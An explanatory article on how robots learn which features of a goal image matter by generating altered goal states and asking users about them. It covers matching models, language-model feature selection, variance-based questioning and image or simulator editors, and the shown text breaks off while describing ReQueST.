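# How robots use altered goal states to ask which features matter

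## What one example of a finished task leaves open

People can tell a robot what to do by describing the task in words, guiding the robot's arm through it, or showing what the scene should look like once the work is done. A picture of the result is easy to give, but many of its details don't matter to the task. The robot will reject results the person would have accepted if it tries to reproduce every detail, and accept what the person considers failures if it ignores too many. One remedy is for the robot to change something in the picture and ask whether the result would still count.

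Suppose a person photographs a red mug on a blue coaster, with the mug's handle to the right, and gives the photograph to a robot as an instance of success. Such a state or image of the finished task is a *goal example*. The person may have wanted any of these:

- any mug on any coaster, because hot mugs mark the table
- the red mug on a coaster, because the red mug is theirs
- any mug on a coaster with its handle to the right, where a right-handed drinker can reach it
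- the red mug on the blue coaster, because the two belong together
- exactly the scene in the photograph

The photograph fits all five. Costinescu and Burschka (2025), in *Adaptation of Task Goal States from Prior Knowledge*, start from a similar case, in which a person moves a mug to another table and a robot has to work out what the person intended. One reading they give is that the mug must be half full and close to its present spot, while the table may be anywhere. An image can also leave things out. *Rearrangement* (2020), which sets out a benchmark problem for household robots, notes that an object hidden from the camera in the goal image may have several valid places.

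A *feature* is a nameable aspect of a scene that can take different values, such as the coaster's color or the handle's direction. A *variant* is a counterfactual goal state, meaning a finished scene that did not occur but might have. The robot creates a variant by changing one or more features of the goal example and keeping the rest the same. A feature is *task-relevant* if changing it can turn success into failure for this user, and *task-irrelevant* otherwise.

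Whether a feature matters can depend on the user. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that must fetch "my mug" and meets a glass one. Some owners would want the robot to handle it like any other mug. Others would consider a glass vessel a cup, not a mug, so for them the material is relevant to the task. A designer cannot know which view an owner will hold before the robot leaves the factory.

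A *reward function* scores states or behavior by how well they meet the user's aims, while a *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing actions from what it observes. The photograph is evidence about the reward function but contains no instructions for moving the arm. Papers on robot learning often use "task-relevant" to mean relevant to the policy. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to factors that causally influence the correct action. A feature can matter to the policy but not to the reward function. For example, a heavier mug may need a firmer grip but meet the user's aims equally well once it is on the coaster.

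### The matching model

The simplest account of success is a matching model. Each state has n features, and e(i) is the value of feature i in the goal example. The user has in mind some set R of task-relevant features. A state s counts as success exactly when s(i) = e(i) for every feature i in R, whatever the values of its other features. The corresponding reward function gives 1 to successful states and 0 to all others.

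The same idea appears in automated planning, where a goal specifies which properties must hold in any goal state (*Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning*, 2026). In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (2010), Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz applied the idea to Simon, a humanoid robot that learned to recognize a "house" as a pink triangle above a square of any color, regardless of the size of either shape.

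Each of the n features is either in R or outside it, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets R. The goal example satisfies the goal each set defines, because it matches itself on every feature. If we count only four features of the mug scene (the mug's color, the handle's direction, the coaster's color and whether the mug stands on the coaster), there are 16 possible goals. Ten features give 1,024, and twenty give more than a million.

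This count is low because the model allows a feature only two roles: it must keep its shown value, or it may take any value. Real users also want things in between. Costinescu and Burschka let each property be fixed, free or confined to a range, and in one of their examples the goal is a container holding between 0.28 and 0.32 liters. If each of four features had four possible values, and the user could allow any selection of values that included the one shown, each feature would have eight possible selections and the scene would be consistent with 4,096 goals. Relations between features add more goals, such as wanting the mug and the coaster to differ in color, which no feature-by-feature list can express. *Where do goals come from?* (2014) gives the most general definition of a goal, as a set of world states that are equivalent for the agent's purpose. The four features above give 256 possible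 states, and 2²⁵⁵ sets of those states contain the goal example. The matching model is crude, but it makes the problem small enough for a short conversation.

### Why more examples may not help

A second photograph, with a white mug instead of the red one, would rule out the half of the goals that require a red mug. In general, if k of the n features have varied across the successful examples, 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ goals remain, however many photographs there are. A hundred photographs of the same blue coaster would leave open whether its color matters, just as the first one did.

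Successful examples can show that a feature is irrelevant, but they can never prove that one is relevant, because they all also fit the one goal among the 2ⁿ whose R is empty. Under that goal, no feature matters and every state counts as success. A learner that weighs probabilities can do somewhat better. If fifty photographs show the mug all over the table but always on a coaster, it can infer that the coaster probably matters. The same reasoning would mislead it into thinking the coaster's color matters, though, because all the coasters in the owner's cupboard are the same color.

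Examples of failure would settle which features matter, but people seldom provide them. Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) observe in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* that demonstrations are positive examples by default, and that showing a robot what not to do is unnatural. Demonstrations can also miss valid ways of succeeding. When 18 people taught a robot to pour cereal, none of their demonstrations came near one acceptable motion that the robot then asked about. The researchers had picked that motion because the arm was hard to guide there, so the result shows that such gaps exist but not how common they are.

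Large datasets have the same bias. *RoboReward* (2026) describes most real-robot datasets as dominated by successes, and creates failures by cutting successful videos short or pairing them with instructions they do not fulfill. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, add that physical failures are costly and sometimes dangerous to collect, and that researchers who train robots by imitation tend to filter them out. They compared three learned reward models, which score robot behavior from video, with human judgments. The models ordered pairs of attempts as people did 72 to 77 percent of the time for picking and placing objects, and 52 to 62 percent of the time for tool use. Guessing would give 50 percent. The judgments covered the whole execution, not only the final scene, and harder tasks differ from easy ones in more ways than how many failures are available. Still, one of the models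 agreed better with people once the researchers included videos of real failures in its prompt. A survey by Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, states that a model that has learned to judge success can reject only the kinds of failed ending that its negative examples cover, unless the instruction itself supplies the distinction.

More data alone does not solve the problem of features that stay constant or always change together. Xing and colleagues studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes, and found that the datasets within it were far less varied than ordinary image datasets. They also trained a policy on data that paired each of two instructions with its own camera position. When they gave the second instruction from the first camera position, the robot carried out the first instruction. It had learned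 to rely on the viewpoint, which was irrelevant to the task but had always changed with the instruction during training.

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, ran a similar test on several policies and found that the outcome depended on the model as well as the data. A small policy called SmolVLA did not follow the viewpoint, but a version built on a different pretrained vision-language model was highly prone to following it after training on the same examples. When the examples don't show which feature matters, what the model learns depends on its own biases, which have no connection to what the user wants.

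The starting state is another clue, since people usually change what they care about. Costinescu and Burschka's system therefore compares the scene before and after a demonstration and asks the user about the properties that changed. Some of these changes are incidental. A person who pours milk into a bowl also empties the carton and may nudge the bowl. It is harder to catch a property that matters but did not change. If the blue coaster was already on the table when the person put the mug down, its color did not change, and a system that asks only about changes will never learn that the coaster had to be blue.

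### One exchange

In the mug scene, the robot can ask the user directly. It starts with 16 possible goals and makes a variant of the scene that matches the photograph except that the coaster is green. It shows this to the user and asks, "Does this still count?" The user says yes. Under the matching model, this rules out the eight goals that require a blue coaster.

Next the robot goes back to the photograph and moves the mug off the coaster, onto the bare table. The user says no. The mug's position is therefore task-relevant, which rules out the four goals that left it free. The four remaining goals all put the mug on the coaster, but they differ over whether the mug must be red and whether its handle must point right.

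The "no" shows which change was unacceptable because the robot had changed only one feature. If the robot had moved the mug and also turned it white, a "no" would have shown that at least one change was unacceptable, but not which. Changing several features at once can still save questions when the answer is "yes".

Both answers also depend on the model's assumption that a feature is either fixed or entirely free. The user accepted one green coaster, and the robot needs that assumption to conclude that any color will do. The assumption is wrong for a user who would accept green but not orange. Likewise, the user rejected one spot on the table, perhaps five inches from the coaster, but said nothing about a mug that overhangs the coaster's edge. For features such as position, a robot needs either more variants or another kind of question.

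### Success questions and feature questions

The robot in this exchange asked *success questions*, in which it showed a variant and asked whether the variant still counted as success. Researchers in active learning, where a learner chooses the examples it wants labeled, call this a label query or a membership query. Cakmak and Thomaz studied label queries in which the robot carried out a whole motion and asked whether it had performed the skill correctly, whereas in a success question about a goal, the robot shows only a final state.

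In a *feature question*, the robot names a feature and asks whether it matters or which values are allowed. Cakmak and Thomaz distinguish four forms. For the coaster, they are "Does the color matter?", "Does it have to be blue?", "Can it be green?" and "What colors can it be?"

"Can the coaster be green?" is broader than the success question about the green coaster. It covers green coasters in general, under whatever mug the user pictures, while the success question concerns one complete scene. A user may accept green coasters in principle and still object on seeing the red mug on a green one.

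One answer to a feature question can replace testing many variants. If the user says that the coaster's color does not matter, the robot need not try orange, white and black. But the robot and user must share a name for the feature and mean the same thing by it. "Does the position matter?" could refer to the mug's place on the coaster, the coaster's place on the table, or both. A success question needs no shared vocabulary, since the user only has to look at a scene and judge it. However, it requires a way to produce the scene, and the robot must work out what the judgment implies.

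### Whose judgment the counterfactual tests

In machine learning, "counterfactual" is more familiar as a term for a kind of explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining an automated decision by stating what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. For example, a bank's system might tell an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 that it would have offered the loan on an income of £45,000. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, formally define the standard problem as finding the smallest change to an input x that makes a classifier h return a chosen different output. They also describe semi-factual, or "even if", explanations, which give a change that leaves the output the same.

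The answers in the mug exchange take the same two forms. The scene would have counted even if the coaster had been green, but it would not have counted if the mug had been off the coaster. A program can run h thousands of times while it searches for a change that flips the output. Here, though, the judge is a person, so the robot has to ask a question for each test and cannot compute the answer beforehand.

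An explanation of the robot's model also cannot replace the user's answer. Wachter and colleagues note that their counterfactual statements describe only a system's beliefs, which may not match reality. Suppose a robot's learned success detector was trained only on blue coasters and rejects a green one. A counterfactual explanation would correctly report that the detector depends on the color blue. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes how altering a sample in this way can expose a model's reliance on a feature with no causal connection to the right answer. But examining the detector cannot show whether blue is such a feature or part of what the user wanted. Peng and colleagues' framework, DFA, treats these as separate questions. It looks for a change to the starting scene that would have made a failed policy act as the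 user wished, then asks the user whether the changed feature should matter.

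## Deciding which features are worth a question

The mug exchange started from four features that someone had already chosen. The photograph shows many more, such as the coaster's material, how full the mug is and how close both are to the table's edge. Before a robot can ask anything, it needs a list of candidate features and some idea of which to ask about first, because few people will answer questions about all of them.

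Including an irrelevant feature in the list wastes a question. Leaving out a relevant one is worse, because the robot will never ask about it and may end the conversation confident in the wrong goal.

### Features written by hand

In the simplest approach, a designer writes the list of features. Simon's features included the shape, color and size of each piece, and DFA describes a scene with a fixed vector of named concepts. Costinescu and Burschka organize concepts in a hierarchy, so the designer can define a property once for a whole class of objects and reuse it in every new task. For example, a mug is a liquid container, which is a container, which is a physical object, and it inherits properties such as location, mass, capacity and current contents from these classes.

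Relations between objects are harder to list because their number grows with the combinations of objects. The system in *Learning Context-Adaptive Task Constraints for Robotic Manipulation* (2020), for example, derives constraints from combinations of coordinate frames, and choosing which frames to include takes expert knowledge.

A feature can also measure something other than what its name suggests. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) used a feature for the distance between a robot's gripper and a stove. It measured the distance to the center of the cooktop, but a user who says that distance to the stove matters probably means the distance to its edge. The gripper could pass close to the edge while the measured distance was still sizable.

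### Features proposed by a language model

Language models can supply a list of features, so people don't have to write one for each task. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes ALGAE, a system that adds one feature at a time. Its reward function is a weighted sum, R(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + … + θₖφₖ(s), where φᵢ(s) is the value of feature i in state s and the weight θᵢ sets how much that feature counts.

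In ALGAE, the robot starts with too few features and computes the best trajectory under its current reward function. ALGAE gives a language model this trajectory and the person's demonstration, labels the robot's trajectory incorrect, and prompts the model for the one feature that best explains the difference. The model writes code to compute that feature. The robot adds the feature to its list, relearns the weights from the demonstrations, and repeats the process until its trajectory is close enough to the person's.

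In one simulated task, a robot arm had to carry coffee without passing over a laptop. Peng and colleagues scored the results from 0 for the worst possible trajectory to 1 for the best. When they changed the arm's destination, ALGAE scored 0.90. A baseline in which the language model listed every feature it thought relevant, without seeing a demonstration, scored 0.53. The advantage was smaller when the arm had to stay away from a person. ALGAE scored 0.66 and the baseline 0.54, while a version in which the model also chose the weights scored 0.67. Models that listed all the features at once tended to list too many, and on a real robot in a cluttered room they included the robot's position relative to every object in the scene.

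Long lists of features do more harm in ALGAE's setting than in a conversation. A learner with three demonstrations and twenty features can fit the demonstrations by coincidence, whereas a robot that asks questions can ask the user about a doubtful feature and drop it if the user says it doesn't matter. ALGAE also needs a wrong trajectory to compare with the right one, and a photograph of a finished task doesn't provide that comparison. The simulated experiments compared trajectories on the true features to decide when to stop adding features, but a robot in someone's home would not know the true features.

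*Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, PLGA, that infers a person's hidden preferences from changes in their behavior. In one example, a person guides a robot straight to the trash can when a shirt is on the floor, but steers it around a drill. The instruction "throw away the can" does not explain the detour. PLGA gives a language model both scenes and asks which preferences could explain the change and how probable each one is. If one explanation stands out, such as avoiding electronics, PLGA accepts it. If the probability is spread over many explanations, PLGA asks the person. The language model then marks each feature as relevant or not given that preference. In the simulations, the features covered up to 48 objects and 17 colors and textures.

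PLGA did better on average than methods that ignored preferences in nine simulated scenarios, though the difference was statistically significant in only four. These scenarios used widely shared preferences, such as avoiding hot objects. The researchers then asked 12 people about personal preferences, such as a favorite food. Participants found stating a preference in a sentence much less effortful and frustrating than correcting a list of features by hand, but saw no significant difference in how well the two methods worked. The researchers nevertheless used the hand-corrected lists, which people had found harder to provide, as the standard for judging the resulting policies.

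*Masked IRL* (2025) also uses a language model to select features. The model turns an instruction into a mask that marks which elements of the state matter. All these systems rely on what language models have learned about people's usual preferences. This helps a robot decide which questions to ask first, but it cannot replace the user's answers. For example, a language model can predict that most people want a mug upright, but not that this user bought the blue coaster to go with the red mug.

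### Features that changed during the demonstration

A robot that also saw the starting scene can begin with whatever changed, as Costinescu and Burschka's system does. They used a depth camera and markers attached to the objects to record a person pouring milk into a bowl, and the system then narrowed down the goal in stages.

The robot first asked which of the changed objects mattered. The user chose the bowl and left out the carton, which was only a means of filling it. Next the robot asked which of the bowl's changed properties mattered, and the user chose its contents. The bowl had ended up with 0.3 liters, and the user set the allowed range to 0.28 to 0.32 liters. The user also widened "this bowl" to any liquid container. The conversation took ten questions.

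These are all feature questions, so the user has to think of the acceptable range without seeing any variants. Ten questions is also a lot for a goal that involves only one quantity in one container. The researchers say the number of questions grows as n × m × p, where n is the number of objects and agents in the scene, m is the largest number of properties any of them has, and p is the largest number of parameters needed to describe a range. Twenty objects with ten properties each and two parameters per range would give 400. Comparing the start and end states keeps the real number far lower, as long as the demonstration changes only a few things. The experiments tested whether the robot could plan how to reach the resulting goals, but did not measure how well users coped with the questions.

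Comparing the two scenes misses any feature that was already right, such as the blue coaster that was on the table from the start. In the milk example, the bowl may have needed to be clean, but the comparison would miss this if it was clean all along. A robot could then pour 0.3 liters into a dirty bowl later and still meet the stated goal.

One response is to treat the starting scene as evidence too. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) argues that a scene where people have been acting reflects what they want. Its algorithm infers a reward function from the initial state by modeling how people would have acted to produce that state. So a coaster on the table is probably there because someone wants it there. The inference is weaker for the coaster's color, since people use whatever coasters they own. Still, the starting scene gives the robot a reason to keep unchanged features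 on the list, below the ones that changed. A robot that has only the photograph cannot use either clue.

### Variation across demonstrations

Repeated demonstrations of a task provide another clue. The 2020 system mentioned above gives properties that stay nearly constant across demonstrations a higher priority than those that vary. If a person sets an object down in different places on a table, its horizontal position changes but its height hardly does, so the robot treats the height as important and the horizontal position as free.

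Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, questioned the inference from high variation to low importance. A person who guides a robot arm carrying coffee has to keep the cup level and avoid obstacles, and may let the distance to a laptop vary even though they care about the laptop. The researchers call such a feature *underspecified*, meaning that the demonstrations give little information about how to handle it. In their model, the probability of a demonstrated trajectory τ is

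P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ)),

where φᵢ(τ) is the total of feature i along the trajectory, θᵢ is how much the user cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how consistently the user attended to it while demonstrating. The two quantities appear only as a product. A product near zero fits a user who does not care, and it fits a user who cares but was concentrating on something else. More demonstrations given in the same way will not separate the two.

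Their system, ASQ, therefore uses high variance as a reason to ask. It works in five steps:

1. A language model, GPT-5.2, filters the candidates one by one. The prompt tells it to keep a feature only if a typical person would expect that ignoring it would commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome, and to reject it when in doubt. In one test, this step had to separate four relevant features from the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker.
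2. For each remaining feature, ASQ computes the variance across the n demonstrations, σᵢ² = Σⱼ(φᵢ(τⱼ) − φ̄ᵢ)² / (n − 1), where φ̄ᵢ is the feature's average. The simulations used ten demonstrations.
3. ASQ compares each variance with two reference distributions, because a spread that is large for one feature may be normal for another. To build them, the researchers simulated demonstrators who pursued some features and ignored the rest, for every possible combination. They repeatedly drew ten demonstrations at random and recorded the variances. This gives the typical variances of each feature when demonstrators pursue it and when they ignore it.
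4. ASQ then scores every possible set H of underspecified features. The score is the prior probability of H multiplied, for each feature, by the probability of its observed variance, using the "ignored" distribution for features in H and the "pursued" distribution for the others. The set with the highest score wins.
5. The robot names the features in the winning set, for example by saying "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop," and asks for more demonstrations that focus on them.

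Suppose the observed variance in laptop distance is six times as probable if the demonstrator ignored the laptop, while the variance in the cup's tilt is five times as probable if the demonstrator was controlling it. If all sets of ignored features are equally probable beforehand, the set containing only laptop distance scores six times as high as the empty set and five times as high as the set containing both features. The calculation treats the variances as independent, although real features are often correlated. Four features give 16 sets to score and eight give 256, which is one reason to filter the list of features first.

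In step 5, the robot names a feature, as in a feature question, but the user responds with a new demonstration instead of a yes or no. ASQ then relearns the reward function, assuming that the user neglected the named features in the original demonstrations and attended mainly to them in the new ones.

In simulation, ASQ recovered the user's reward function with fewer extra demonstrations than a robot that picked features at random. Height above the table was an exception, because trajectories that did well on the other three features often did well on height too. Neglecting height therefore did little harm, which shows that an underspecified feature is not always worth a question.

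### What the user study measured

Merker and colleagues also ran a study in which 12 people guided a real robot arm carrying a mug. They told participants to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and people. Each participant gave new demonstrations under three conditions, in which the robot gave no guidance, first performed the movement it had learned so far, or named the feature it was uncertain about.

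The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations improved the learned reward function, on a scale where 1 is the full range between the worst and best test trajectories. Naming the feature raised the score by 0.021 on average. The score fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after the robot's own performance. The difference between conditions was statistically significant (F(2,22) = 14.94, p < .001), but the gap between naming the feature and either alternative was only about 4 percent of the scale.

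Much of the benefit also came from how the researchers analyzed the data. They gave the named feature extra weight only when the robot had named it, because that was the only condition where they had grounds to assume participants were attending to it. Without the extra weight, demonstrations from that condition lowered the score by 0.017, about as much as those from the other conditions. With the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. So the benefit came mostly from knowing what the person was attending to, which let the robot interpret the demonstrations differently. Workload did not differ significantly. Five participants preferred the named feature, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance.

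The ambiguous wording also caused problems. Some participants took "uncertain about distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance and moved closer than before, while others stayed as far away as they could. When the question is about a goal state, showing a variant could avoid this ambiguity, because the user would be judging one visible distance.

The study did not test the variance calculation, because the robot always named the correct feature. It also could not show whether the question separates indifference from inattention, since the researchers had told everyone that all four features mattered. They suggest an extension in which the robot would name the uncertain features and ask whether they matter before collecting demonstrations. It could then skip demonstrations for any feature the user says does not matter.

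### When variance misleads

A feature can have low variance by accident. *Learn the Task, Not the Schedule* (2026) discusses two-armed robots whose training demonstrations always move one arm before the other. That order may be necessary or it may be the demonstrator's habit, and more demonstrations with the same order cannot show which. ASQ would not help here, because it asks about features that vary, and its variance test cannot distinguish a feature that stayed constant by chance from one that the person controlled carefully.

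A feature that stays constant is informative only if something would otherwise have made it vary. In *Shades of Success*, Genua, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) created this variation for a system that learns which spatial relations a task constrains. They simulated 30 successful demonstrations of each task with randomized starting positions. If the demonstrations still agreed along some direction, as when a peg has to line up with its hole, the system treated that direction as constrained. It identified the constraints with 94 percent accuracy across seven tasks. The 2020 system relies on people for the same kind of variation, so its developers advise users to vary the target position as much as possible, which few people would think to do at home.

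A robot with only one photograph of the goal can't compute a feature's variance, because the formula divides by zero when n = 1. It has to order its questions by other means, such as a language model's guesses, the user's earlier goal examples or a record of the starting scene.

The language-model filter can remove features that matter to a particular user, because ASQ's prompt asks about a typical person and rejects doubtful features. In the mug scene, it would probably reject the coaster's color, since few people would call a green coaster a clearly undesirable outcome. The robot would then never ask the user who wants the blue coaster about color. Moving doubtful features to the end of the list would be safer than deleting them. Wrongly doubting a feature also does harm if the robot acts on its doubt before asking. *Asking Smarter Questions*, which uses the same diagnosis to choose preference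 questions, reports that a robot that wrongly doubts a well-taught feature performs worse until the user's answers replace what it discarded.

### When the feature is not on the list

Suppose the user wants the logo on the mug to face the room, but the list of features has no entry for the logo. The robot changes the coaster's color, then the mug's color, and leaves the logo where it was. The user's answers are consistent, and the robot concludes that any mug on any coaster will do. It may then put the next mug down with its logo facing the wall.

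The logo might also move with a feature that is on the list. If the robot turns the handle to the left, the logo turns too, and the user says no. The robot concludes that the handle's direction matters. That conclusion works for this mug but not for one with its logo on the other side.

Contradictory answers can reveal that the robot's list of features is incomplete. If the user accepts one scene and rejects another, and the two have the same values for every listed feature, no goal defined on those features can fit both answers. The user may have made a mistake, so the robot would have to repeat the question or ask for the reason. But a missing feature can cause such a contradiction only if it varies between the scenes, so the more carefully the robot fixes everything except the feature it is asking about, the less likely it is to discover that the list is incomplete.

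The user can also correct the list directly. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system that revises a robot's features when a person objects to what the robot does. It can correct a list that lacks a relevant feature, includes an irrelevant one, or describes a feature too narrowly. If the user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can add the distance to the laptop as a feature, broaden that feature to cover all electronics, and remove an irrelevant one such as the distance to a bowl.

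The researchers compared FLEX with ALGAE, which can only add features, and with a method that starts from an exhaustive list and has a language model remove features that look irrelevant. Scores again ran from 0 to 1. In simulated navigation tasks, ALGAE scored 1.00 when the list was only missing a feature, but 0.59 when a feature needed broadening. The exhaustive-list method scored 1.00 when the task called only for removing features, but 0.43 when it called for both adding and removing them. FLEX scored at least 0.91 throughout. Starting with a long list therefore doesn't guarantee a high score if a language model decides what to cut.

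Twelve people then typed corrections for simulated robots and rated FLEX significantly higher than either alternative at understanding their intent. The study assigned them common preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The researchers acknowledge that the language model's common sense fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences, and the preference about the logo may be one of these. FLEX also depends on the user noticing a mistake, so the mug's owner would have to see the mug facing the wall before correcting it.

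## Producing the altered scene

Once the robot has chosen a feature to ask about, it needs a scene in which that feature is different. The *editor* that produces this scene is a function E that takes a scene s, a feature i and a new value v, and returns a variant s′ = E(s, i, v). A perfect editor would make the requested change, so that s′(i) = v, and leave every other feature j unchanged, so that s′(j) = s(j).

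Both conditions are easy to meet with a list of named values like the one DFA uses, because a program can overwrite a single entry. But people judge scenes, so the robot must show them a picture or a real arrangement of objects, which is much harder to change in only one respect.

### How a side effect spoils the question

Suppose the robot asks an image model to make a blue coaster green. The model does, but also moves the mug so that it hangs over the coaster's edge. The user doesn't care about the color but rejects the image because of the overhang. Since the robot requested only the color change, it concludes that the coaster has to be blue.

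A "no" is weaker evidence that the color matters when edits often have side effects the user would reject. Suppose the robot starts with a 30 percent probability that the color matters, and one edit in ten has such a side effect. The user then says no either because the color matters (0.3) or because it doesn't but the side effect is unacceptable (0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07). After a "no", the probability that the color matters is 0.3/0.37, or about 81 percent. If four edits in ten have such a side effect, it is only 52 percent.

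A "yes" is more reliable than a "no" when the editor makes an unrequested change. Under the matching model, a user who accepts a green coaster with the mug overhanging it has accepted both the new color and the mug's position. But a "yes" misleads the robot when the editor fails to make the requested change. If the coaster in the picture is still blue, the user is approving the original scene, and the robot wrongly concludes that any color will do.

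The robot can measure the variant's features and compare them with those of the goal example before it asks the user. This catches side effects only in features on the robot's list. Showing the two scenes side by side gives the user a chance to notice side effects in other features.

### Simulators

A simulator stores each object's shape, position and mass as numbers, so it can change one of them and draw the result. In *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning*, Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues (2026) built an editor that does this for a robot that has to find a substitute for a familiar tool. In one task, the robot can pull a puck toward itself with a hockey stick. A vision-language model, which takes images and text, suggests features of the stick that might matter, such as the length of the shaft and the angle of the blade. A shape-editing program then changes one feature at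 a time, and the robot tries each altered stick in simulation. The simulator can also change the stick's mass directly.

After finding which features matter individually, the system tests combinations of their values. It eliminates the irrelevant features first because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features.

In this system, physics determines the result, since the stick either pulls the puck or doesn't. Physics can also determine whether a mug will stand on a coaster, but not whether the user would accept a green one. To find that out, the robot would have to show the user the simulated scene.

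A simulator needs a three-dimensional model of every object that matters. *VerifLM* (Chen, Chen and Chou, 2026) compares ready-made models with models the robot builds itself. Its system works out where to place an object, such as a plate in a rack. The system found a successful placement in 160 of 216 trials with ready-made models, and in 146 when it reconstructed the objects from a single color and depth image.

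One image doesn't reveal an object's mass or friction, so a vision-language model guessed three sets of values. The researchers combined these with three possible sizes for each of the two objects, which gave 27 simulated worlds, and favored placements that worked in many of them. On the real robot, this raised successes from 92 to 130 out of 216, compared with using a single reconstruction. It reduced errors such as overestimating a cup's size, which makes a feasible stack look impossible. A robot that made this error when asking a question might show the user a mug too large for the coaster and get a "no" about its size.

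### Image-editing models

An image-editing model needs only the photograph and an instruction such as "make the coaster green". But it has no separate record of the objects, so other parts of the scene may change too. Chen and colleagues identify four common errors in edited goal images: the model moves the camera, distorts an object, displaces an object that should have stayed still, or draws physically impossible contact.

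VerifLM starts from such an image and uses the simulator to correct it. When the researchers skipped the correction and took the object's position straight from the image, successful placements fell from 160 to 84. Some of those failures came from the software that estimated depth and position, not from the edit. The uncorrected image was good enough in 19 of 24 trials for putting a mug on a plate, but in none of 24 for standing two plates in the slots of a rack.

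A user can probably tell from an imperfect picture whether a mug on a plate is acceptable. But if the robot asks whether the mug may sit two centimeters off center, errors of that size in the image make the answer useless. The robot may also fail to recover a workable position from a picture that looks fine, so the user will have approved a goal the robot can't reproduce.

### Accuracy matters more to a policy than realism

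In October 2026, Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues tested which qualities of a generated goal image help a robot, in *Goal Images Are Control Targets*. They used policies that act on a picture of the desired result and changed only the image generator. They then scored the images on 15 qualities and compared the scores with how often the robots, all simulated, succeeded.

On the CALVIN benchmark, with nine generators and two policies, the correlation between success and choosing the right object was 0.92 for one policy and 0.95 for the other. The correlations were 0.90 and 0.88 for showing the right final state, and 0.25 and 0.07 for photorealism. On a second benchmark, SIMPLER-Bridge, the correlations were 0.85 for the right object, 0.66 for the right final state and 0.02 for photorealism. The SIMPLER-Bridge correlations are less reliable because the robots rarely succeeded there. The best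 generator led to 12 successes in 96 attempts, and several led to only two.

The researchers also built their own generator, SGE-Goal, which marks where the object is, then where it should end up, and then draws the picture. During training, a penalty discourages changes outside the marked regions. On single-step CALVIN tasks, one policy succeeded 73.1 percent of the time with SGE-Goal's images and 73.6 percent with real images of the finished task. It succeeded 63.3 percent of the time with images from Gemini 3 Pro Image, a much larger commercial model whose pictures scored higher for photorealism. The gap grew when each generated image was the starting point for the next edit. After five steps, the success rates were 30.9 percent with SGE-Goal and 4.4 percent with Gemini, which suggests that a robot should make each variant from the original photograph instead of editing an earlier variant.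 On SIMPLER-Bridge, however, Gemini did slightly better.

Success also correlated with the score for unrequested color changes, at 0.59 to 0.87 depending on the policy and benchmark. Chatterjee and colleagues report the strength of this correlation but not its direction, and they found no consistent pattern across kinds of side effect. A policy trained to move objects might ignore a change in the coaster's shade that would determine a person's answer.

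These correlations describe policies, so they don't show that realism is unimportant when a person is judging. People may struggle with unnatural examples that a policy handles well. Showing the right object in the right state matters for people too, because if either is wrong, the person is judging a different scene from the one the robot meant to ask about. In one of the study's failure cases, the system should have placed a fork to the left of a pot but marked a position on top of the pot. A user shown a fork on the pot might well say no, and the robot would record that forks don't belong to the left of pots.

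In another experiment in the study, a third policy's success rate varied by 20 percentage points across the nine generators when it had only the goal image. When the researchers also gave it the correct written instruction, the range shrank to 4 points, because the policy could solve most tasks from the words and largely ignored the image. If a robot says "I've made the coaster green" and asks whether the scene still counts, the user may likewise answer from the sentence and overlook errors in the picture. This protects the answer from side effects, but the user is then judging whether the coaster's color matters rather than whether the pictured scene is a success.

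### Reducing side effects

For *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) needed thousands of goal images for simulated robot tasks. One model located the relevant objects and listed which could move. A second model then edited the starting image under the rule "Apply the smallest physical change that satisfies the final state". They instructed it to preserve the camera, lighting, background, number of objects and size of each object. For some tasks, a mask also restricted the edit to certain parts of the image.

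A third model reviewed the 7,032 new images. It passed 90.7 percent, failed 7.7 percent and marked 1.6 percent as uncertain. The researchers regenerated the rest until they passed a looser standard that tolerated small differences in size and perspective. The model checked only whether each image looked right and matched the instruction, not whether the scene was physically possible. The process also needed a handwritten description of the objects and final state for each of the 50 kinds of task, which a household robot wouldn't have for a new goal.

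Even so, about one image in ten failed on the first attempt. Not every defect would change a user's answer, but the earlier calculation shows how much a robot could lose if most did.

### Generated trajectories and ReQueST

A third kind of editor generates a whole trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. The best-known early example is ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"), which Reddy, Dragan and colleagues introduced in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019). It generates trajectories the agent has never carried out and learns a reward function from the labels a user gives them.

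ReQueST begins with a generative model trained on recorded behavior. The model gives the probability of a trajectory τ as

p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) · p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …,

where s₀ is the starting state and each later factor is the probability of the next state, given the current state and action. ReQueST then looks for the trajectory that maximizes

J(τ) + λ log p(τ).

J(τ) estimates how useful the user's labels would be, and log p(τ) is higher for more realistic trajectories. The number λ sets the weight given to realism.

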